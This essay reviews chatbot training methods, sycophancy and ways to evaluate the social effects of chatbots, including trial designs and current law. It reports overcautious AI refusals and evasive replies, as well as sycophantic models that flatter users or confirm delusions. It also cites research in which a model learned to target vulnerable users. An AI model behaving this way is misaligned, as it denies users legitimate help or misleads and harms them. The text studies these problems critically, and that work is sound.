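Small, old models cannot show how often current chatbots refuse needlessly, but developers now treat excessive caution as a fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's rules require the chatbot to write the plan without first insisting on an ethical justification.

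### Replacing raters with principles

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI partly to get rid of evasive refusals. The method uses written principles and AI feedback in place of human ratings of harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that when a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, even though the criticisms were sometimes inaccurate or overstated. When crowdworkers compared the finished models, those trained with AI feedback were less harmful than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness, and they were almost never evasive.

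However, the comparison gave the new method an advantage. The crowdworkers who judged the models were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers whose ratings had trained the older RLHF model were not told this, and they often rewarded evasion. Better instructions for human annotators might have produced some of the same improvement, but the experiment did not test this.

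Models trained too much on AI feedback also became harsh towards users or added stock phrases to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This is close to sycophancy, although no human had rated the model's answers for harmlessness. The theorem by Shapira and colleagues allows for this because it also applies to AI feedback.

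Bai and colleagues found that it helped to rewrite some principles to discourage overreaction and to limit the AI rater's confidence. When the rater reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100 percent, and models trained on these ratings gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore kept every probability between 40 and 60 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6, and a 60 percent preference to a gap of about 0.4.

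*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than "opaque choices by crowdworkers". This is an advantage, but a model may not follow the published principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on such principles follows any specific one. It also reports that Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour.

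### The companies' current rules

Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list of principles, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. The new document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and plays "a crucial role" in training.

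The constitution influenced Claude before the public could read it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the full version in January 2026. At over 35,000 tokens, it explains far more than 16 short principles could, but few users will read it all.

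OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. Its rule against sycophancy is a default. OpenAI says it values people's autonomy and does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. This policy limits how far a chatbot can impose its makers' morals on users. It gives less protection to someone who wants the chatbot to make their decisions for them, like the people in Anthropic's records who repeatedly left decisions to Claude.

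On dependence, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise rules out keeping people talking purely for profit, but someone still has to decide when time spent in conversation is beneficial.

Anthropic has tried a stricter approach. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an instruction for Claude to be "especially careful" not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. One participant objected that this could be bad for people who have no other relationships. The objection is reasonable, because a chatbot that keeps its distance does not by itself give a lonely person friends. Whether the instruction helps depends on whether such users turn to other people or just become lonelier.

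The main drawback of written rules is that the company's judgement replaces some of the annotators'. Two of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are to prevent serious harm to users and others, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Annotators have little reason to care about OpenAI's reputation, but the staff who approve the rules have good reason to. The two goals often call for the same behaviour, since harming users is bad publicity. They may conflict when frank advice would help the user but expose the company to a lawsuit. Written rules at least let outsiders see the goal of protecting the company and object to it, which they could not do with a dataset of private ratings.

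### Asking the public

One way to limit the company's influence is to let other people write the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. They used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose statements and vote on one another's. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not satisfy.

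*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The researchers had tried to soften majority rule by sorting participants into two groups with different voting patterns and scoring each statement by

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. To enter the constitution, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723. Since neither probability can exceed 1, at least 72.3 percent of each group had to agree. Suppose group A contains 65 percent of the participants. If 95 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B support a statement, about 76 percent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.38 and it fails. The rule protects group B, but not a small minority scattered across both groups.

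Voters mostly agreed with one another. For the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using for Claude. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

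Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. This makes the comparison unusually clean.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The model trained on the public's constitution was also less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, the stereotype test on which reinforcement learning had made Sparrow do worse. One of the largest improvements was on disability, which the public had specifically mentioned.

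The last two rows use the Elo rating system from chess. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so raters found Anthropic's version very slightly more harmless, a difference the researchers describe as only just statistically significant. The direction of the difference is uncertain, because the paper's table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

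Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists consider the landing real. On political opinion questions, however, the public's model declined to answer more often. Its answers also matched those of every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because the public had asked for impartiality.

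The participants did not represent everyone affected by chatbots. They all lived in the United States, and the researchers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. The sample matched the population for age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not account for race. The researchers also had considerable influence over the result because they supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, chose the cut-off, merged similar ideas and reworded them for training. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, even though people are most likely to disagree about such conflicts.

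The experiment showed that public input is practical, but it did not give the public any power over Claude. Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing of the 2026 constitution for Anthropic, with comments from colleagues and outside reviewers. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in its Model Spec, through feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs", which it calls collective alignment. But a group of OpenAI staff approves every final version.

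Other methods don't require everyone to agree on a single set of rules. A developer can adapt a model to each person, as in PRISM-X, or train it to give a mixture of answers that reflects people's disagreements. Personalisation gives someone with unusual views more influence over their own chatbot, but it gives no influence to people outside the conversation, who may have the most to lose if the chatbot always takes the user's side.

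### Training against sycophancy

In early 2025, a new version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy. It asked for models that would act as "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The rule did not prevent the worst public example of sycophancy, a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, because OpenAI did not yet test for sycophancy before a launch.

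OpenAI has since released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to check as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. It tests for sycophancy separately. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec better than older ones, though it says a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by new rules. It also says that its public models do not fully comply, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec. A few short examples can show whether a model usually follows a rule, but they would probably miss failures that build up over a long conversation, like those in Anthropic's records.

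Independent tests indicate that developers can make sycophancy rare, but that not all have done so. Among the 14 chatbots that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested in 2026, the best almost never agreed inappropriately, while the worst did so nearly half the time. These results cannot confirm OpenAI's reported progress, because the researchers used different prompts from OpenAI's and did not compare versions of the same model before and after such training.

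The Integrity Institute's critique of Claude's constitution, *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, argues that language models still tend to affirm users and mirror their beliefs, and that long conversations can become feedback loops. Anthropic's own records partly support this. Sharma and colleagues found sycophantic confirmations of delusions in conversations from December 2025, after Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the constitution. Such cases were rare, and the study did not compare models trained with and without the constitution, so the constitution may have prevented many others.

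Reducing sycophancy can make a chatbot less popular. If the link between sycophancy and ratings in PRISM-X is causal, making a model two points less sycophantic on the ten-point scale would lower its rating by 4.5 points out of 100, about as much as training on everyone's preferences had raised it. The protests over the removal of GPT-4o suggest that some users would feel the change more strongly.

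A chatbot can disagree without being cold. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's approval changed people's judgements and a warm tone did not. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. A developer who wants a kind and candid chatbot therefore has to reward both qualities together, and check that improving one has not weakened the other.

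### Whether a better reward is enough

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that making a chatbot safer doesn't have to make it less useful. About half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable result of making models safer. They attribute much of this trade-off to poor data and oversimplified aims. A model that refuses a harmless question because it contains the word "Muslim" is neither helpful nor safe, so fixing that fault involves no trade-off.

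Several results support this view. Larger reward models could learn both aims at once, a change of method almost eliminated evasive replies, and a different constitution reduced bias without any loss of skill. Researchers could recognise these faults in a single reply, and once they knew what a better reply looked like, they could write a principle or collect examples to encourage it. A user's growing dependence is harder to correct this way, because each reply may look kind and sensible on its own.

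It is wrong, or at least premature, to say that training on approval will always bring these harms back. The least sycophantic chatbot in the 2026 comparison had presumably had preference fine-tuning like the others, and stronger selection with Anthropic's reward model did not make disempowering replies much more common. Removing human approval would not solve the problem either, since training on AI feedback has produced excessive reassurance.

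The argument from commercial incentives is harder to dismiss. A developer may know how to train a more candid model and still prefer the flattering one, because users rate it more highly and protest when it is withdrawn. OpenAI faced such a choice in April 2025, when it trusted the users in its trial over its uneasy expert testers. Its promise not to optimise for revenue is a sensible response to this pressure. But the Model Spec does not describe all of OpenAI's training, and the company does not publish how much users' approval counts towards the reward, so outsiders cannot check whether it keeps the promise.

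## How the social effects should be evaluated

A developer that changes a chatbot's training reward has to find out whether people are better off as a result. OpenAI's checks before its April 2025 update did not establish this. By then, researchers had proposed broader ways to evaluate chatbots, but developers seldom report using them.

### The model, its users and society

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided evaluation into three layers. Capability tests examine a system's output, data and components. Tests of human interaction examine how the system affects the people who use it. Studies of systemic impact look for effects on society, the economy and the environment. For example, a capability test can count a chatbot's false answers, and an experiment can show whether users believe them. Whether the public ends up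 worse informed also depends on what else people read and whether they have fact-checkers they trust.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested what models can do. Many of the same researchers reviewed more than 200 evaluations for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) and found the same thing. Researchers have since run many more experiments on users and studied millions of real conversations, but they still seem to measure effects on society as a whole the least.

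Tests that involve conversation have gaps too. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most evaluations test single replies to prompts written by researchers, and those with longer exchanges mostly assume that the user is malicious. Long-term studies are rarer still. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) classified 91 records of research on emotional support by chatbots and found none that followed users over a long period or tested whether they had become better at coping. Of the 60 papers that built a system, 57 aimed mainly to relieve distress, and only one named a risk such as dependence or sycophancy. The review has not yet included full-text reading or a human check of its coding, so the exact counts may change.

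*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) is a guide that lists seven subjects developers can test before anyone uses a system: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance between groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour behind the data. Five more subjects, including "trustworthiness and autonomy", require studying people and institutions. The first seven do not include sycophancy, so a developer could complete all of those tests without learning whether the system flatters its users. The guide also concentrates on harmful impacts, so following it would not produce the net effect that Liu had in mind.

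### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues checked how well these seven subjects are covered in practice. They read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it properly). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers checked every developer's report for all seven subjects but searched for outside papers about each subject, so those papers nearly always had something to report.

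Only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of annotators and moderators, which outsiders can hardly investigate without the company's help. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, but the remark is consistent with the decline in scores for reporting on bias and environmental impact.

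The review left out the five subjects that involve people and society because they vary with how a model is used. Its scores therefore don't measure how often developers check for dependence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of questions about 13 companies, including which data from its own products a company trains on, whether it tells users, what instructions it gives its data workers and how much it pays them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models and what effects this has. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour because the 2025 index added new questions and companies. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish.

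### A worked evaluation of thumbs-up ratings

Suppose a company wants to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward, as OpenAI did. It should train two versions that differ only in whether the reward includes these ratings, using the same starting model, prompts and other reward signals for both.

A third version, trained with randomly shuffled user ratings, could test OpenAI's suspicion that its April changes had diluted the main reward signal. Shuffled ratings would also dilute that signal, but they contain no information about what users like. If this version flatters people as much as the one trained with real ratings, dilution is the likely cause. If only the version with real ratings becomes more flattering, the likely cause is users' tastes. Training runs can also differ by chance, so the company should repeat each one if it can afford to.

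The ratings may be harmful only in combination with other features, such as memory. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect. The company could test both versions with memory on and off to see whether the ratings and memory are more harmful together.

It would then assign users at random to one version for a month and measure more than their approval.

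| Outcome | Measurement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether users answer a factual question correctly after discussing it, including those who started with a false belief | Same day |
| Regret | Whether users who acted on advice would do so again | One and six months |
| Relationships | Whether users who described a quarrel have since talked to the other person, apologised or made up | One and six months |
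| Dependence | How well users handle a similar problem without the chatbot, and how often they see other people | One and six months |
| Severe cases | Conversations that confirm a delusion or encourage self-harm, found by a classifier and checked by people | Throughout |

Each outcome has a weakness that another can partly make up for. Someone who has adopted a false belief may not regret it, so the accuracy test matters even when regret is low. Repairing a relationship is usually good, but a woman leaving a violent husband should not be counted as a failure. To evaluate relationship repair, the company would need people to read a sample of cases and judge whether the advice was sound.

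Follow-up is difficult because models change often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A check after one month fits that schedule, but results after six months may be about a model that nobody uses any more. The company could keep a small random group of users on the older version for longer to learn about slow effects and apply the findings to later updates.

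People who have had a bad experience may also stop answering surveys. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other reply after six months, the remaining users in the two groups are no longer comparable. The company should report both response rates and use the first day's data to check who left.

Some of the people at risk never use the chatbot. Users could invite a partner or relative to fill in a short survey, and that person could give their own consent. But a user who suspects his mother of spying on him would rarely invite her, so the company would have to count conversations in which a user plans to confront or report a particular person. It would also have to give people who don't use the chatbot a way to complain.

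### How many conversations the test needs

Severe cases are rare, so a small trial will usually miss a change in their number. Suppose that 0.10 percent of conversations are severe without the ratings and 0.15 percent with them. The lower rate is close to the share of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as having severe potential to distort reality. A common standard is a test that detects a real difference 80 percent of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no difference. The number of conversations needed in each group is then about

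n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With p₀ at 0.0010 and p₁ at 0.0015, n is about 78,000.

In a trial with 10,000 conversations per group, the expected number of severe cases would be 10 for the model trained without the ratings and 15 for the model trained with them. The trial would detect this difference only about 17 percent of the time, and about one time in seven, the worse model would have fewer severe cases. Yet over 100 million conversations, the same difference would amount to 50,000 additional severe cases.

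In practice, the test needs more than 78,000 conversations per group, for two reasons. First, conversations by the same person resemble one another, so ten from one user are less informative than ten from different users. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ measures their similarity. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the test needs about 149,000 conversations per group. Second, classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 conversations, the false alarms alone raise the requirement from 78,000 to about 141,000.

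Studying vulnerable people separately can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to target a small group, in this case 2 percent of users. If the whole increase fell on 2 percent of conversations, the severe rate in that group would rise by 2.5 percentage points, for example from 1 to 3.5 percent. About 550 conversations per group would be enough to detect that rise. The company would have to know in advance whom to study, so it should name several candidate groups, such as teenagers, people in distress and the heaviest users. It should also get advice on how to help participants in a crisis, because it would be wrong to let them deteriorate to keep the comparison clean.

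### Why approval can rise in the same test

Suppose the ratings also raise the share of thumbs-up from 80 to 82 percent. With 10,000 rated conversations per group, the company would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting this improvement, but still only a 17 percent chance of detecting the increase in severe cases.

The severe cases hardly affect the approval score. Even if users gave every additional one a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, approval would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. Users may even like them, as the ratings of Claude's conversations suggest.

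### A rule for stopping the launch

In many trials, developers release the update unless the results show a statistically significant harm. With 10,000 conversations per group, the harmful update would pass under this rule about five times in six.

A safer rule requires the company to show that the update is acceptable. Before the test, the company sets the largest increase in the rate of severe cases that it would tolerate, say 0.05 percentage points. It launches the update only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below that limit. If both groups of 10,000 conversations had exactly 10 severe cases, the interval would still extend to almost 0.09 points, and the company would have to collect more data. An update that is no worse than the current model would need about 63,000 conversations per group for an 80 percent chance of passing. An update that raised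 the rate by 0.05 points would pass about one time in 40.

Somebody has to decide how many more severe conversations to accept in exchange for better everyday answers, because statistics cannot set that limit. It would be better if that person did not run the product. Before seeing any results, the company should also name the few outcomes that can block a launch. If it tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, a harmless update would have a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test, and staff would soon learn to explain failures away.

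### Effects across a population

Even this test would miss some effects, because an effect can be too small to notice in any one user but large across a country. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of many people relying on the same few systems and producing increasingly similar work. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which AI tools improved people's individual creative work but made the work as a whole less varied.

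Randomly assigning individuals also fails when they influence one another. If half the pupils in a school get a chatbot that often uses the word "nuanced", the other half will read it in their classmates' essays and may start using it too. The two groups would then look alike even though the chatbot had affected both.

A staggered release avoids much of this problem. The company gives an update to some randomly chosen schools, cities or language communities first, and to the rest a few months later. Researchers can then compare places that have the update with places still waiting for it, and measure how similar people's essays or opinions are within each place. The main drawback is a smaller effective sample size. If the trial covers 20 cities with 10,000 people each, and people in the same city are only slightly alike (ρ = 0.001), then by the formula above the 200,000 people provide only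 about as much information as 18,000 independent ones.

Panel surveys, which question the same people every few months, suit slower changes. They can show whether heavy users' views converge over several years, but not whether chatbots are the reason. To test that, researchers could ask a randomly chosen part of the panel to stop using chatbots for a while. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Such a trial would measure the effect of chatbots as a whole, so researchers would still need to compare two versions of one model to isolate the effect of feedback training.

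Independent researchers depend on companies for saved versions of models, records of which users had which version, and conversations with private details removed. Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith evaluations, since some developers fear that negative findings will be used against them. Benchmarks made of fixed questions cannot replace access to these models and records. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) warns that such benchmarks are often of doubtful validity, and that studies improvised for a single case rarely scale.

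### Judging chatbots by how they change preferences

All these designs compare outcomes that somebody has already decided are good or bad. But a chatbot may change what its users want, and then their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether it helped them. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it changes people's preferences over time. One of their conditions is that people should endorse the result when they look back. Another limits how far the system may move them:

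Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]), with Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step and ΣΔ(t) ≤ B

Here θ_t stands for a person's preferences at time t, π is the system under test, and π₀ is a baseline. E is the expected value and d measures distance. The limit δ prevents sudden changes, and B limits the total change. Further conditions require that the system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, make their wishes conflict with their deeper values, or close off their options when it is unsure what they want.

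In the worked evaluation, the version without thumbs-up ratings could serve as the baseline, and users could answer questions about their values before and after using the chatbot. But a formula that compares averages could miss the influence of a sycophantic model. Suppose half the users rate their support for a policy at 3 out of 10 and half at 7, and the chatbot agrees with everybody until the first group rates it at 2 and the second at 8. The average stays at 5, so the measured influence is zero, although everyone has moved by a point. To detect this change, researchers would have to compare people who started with similar views.

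Later endorsement is also unreliable on its own, because a chatbot that changes someone's values may change the standard by which they judge it. A man persuaded by a chatbot to cut off his family may later be glad he did. Carroll and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which requires a system to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a person might have. As Kanwal and Tran explain, doing nothing always passes this test, so applying it would often lead the system to do nothing. A good teacher would probably fail it, since some pupils start out not wanting to learn.

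Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that doing nothing is a bad baseline for someone with an addiction, and they do not specify the baseline, the distance measure or any of the limits. People's answers about their values also depend on how a question is worded. The proposal gives a reason to record users' values before a release as well as after, but it is not yet a test that a company could pass or fail.

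### What the law requires and what companies have promised

In 2023 Casper and colleagues proposed a list of disclosures for developers using RLHF. It includes how they chose and trained their annotators, what type of feedback they collected, how they checked its quality, and whether they treated disagreement as noise. Developers would also report tests of the reward model and the finished chatbot, and their plans for correcting failures after release. They could share sensitive details privately with auditors. The weight of each reward signal would be a sensible addition. No law appears to require the full list.

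The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers harm to other people as well as to the user. It is unclear whether "purposefully" applies to behavior that a model learned from ratings. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or poverty makes them easier to exploit.

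Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. The code mainly addresses strategic influence on large populations or powerful decision-makers, so everyday flattery may fall outside it. In July 2026 the EU postponed separate duties for systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

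American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, adds protections for minors and requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report crisis referrals to the state every year. The referral counts could reveal a sudden change after an update, but neither law requires companies to compare a model before and after a change in its training. California's separate law on frontier models deals with catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and would not cover harm spread across thousands of private conversations.

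Companies have promised more than these laws demand. OpenAI has pledged to block launches over a model's behaviour and to publish sycophancy tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The evaluators could greatly help research on RLHF if companies let them compare saved versions of a model and publish their findings. But a company could keep its promise by admitting them only to look for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, without anyone checking whether its users had become more dependent.
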